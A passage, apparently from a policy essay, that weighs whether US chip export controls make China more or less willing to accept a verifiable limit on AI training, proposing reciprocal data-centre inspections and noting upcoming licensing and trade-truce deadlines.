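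If Chinese leaders see a limit on training as the next stage of containment, they are likely to refuse inspectors and spend more on Huawei. The controls meant to make a pause possible abroad would then have made China, the most important country to include, less willing to join.

Supporters of controls reply that a large US lead in computing will make China willing to negotiate. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have 12 times China's computing power in 2027 if the controls are strictly enforced. A country that far behind would have little hope of winning the race and a lot to gain from stopping the leader. The September agreement gives this argument some support, because China accepted an AI channel while already under chip controls.

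But setting up a channel is easy. Being behind gives China a reason to negotiate only if it believes the United States would give up its lead in exchange, and Amodei, for one, would keep the controls during the talks. Chinese leaders could also decide to wait, since the same forecast shows the lead shrinking to fivefold by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows quickly. The rare-earth dispute shows that pressure can produce a deal, but in that deal each side lifted a restriction it could quickly restore, while an agreement on training would require each side to accept inspectors for years.

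The United States could do most to settle the question by putting a binding limit on its own developers and letting outsiders verify that they comply. It could then offer to lift the Remote Access Rule for data centres whose operators let inspectors confirm that no customer exceeded the same limit. If American developers had really stopped at the limit and Beijing still refused the offer, fear of containment would be a poor explanation.

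China could test American motives now by offering to open Huawei's large site at Horinger to inspectors in return for the same access to an American data centre. It could also offer to keep a planned training run below an agreed limit if an American company did the same. If Washington rejected a verifiable offer like these and kept its controls, Chinese suspicions would look justified.

Some evidence will come sooner, because the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies above the threshold need licences by 17 February. If Trump relaxes the licensing rule in exchange for farm purchases or lower tariffs, Chinese officials will have good reason to treat later controls as bargaining chips too, even if an American president presents them as necessary for human survival. If he enforces the rule and the AI dialogue still goes ahead, it will be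 harder to argue that controls rule out cooperation on safety.
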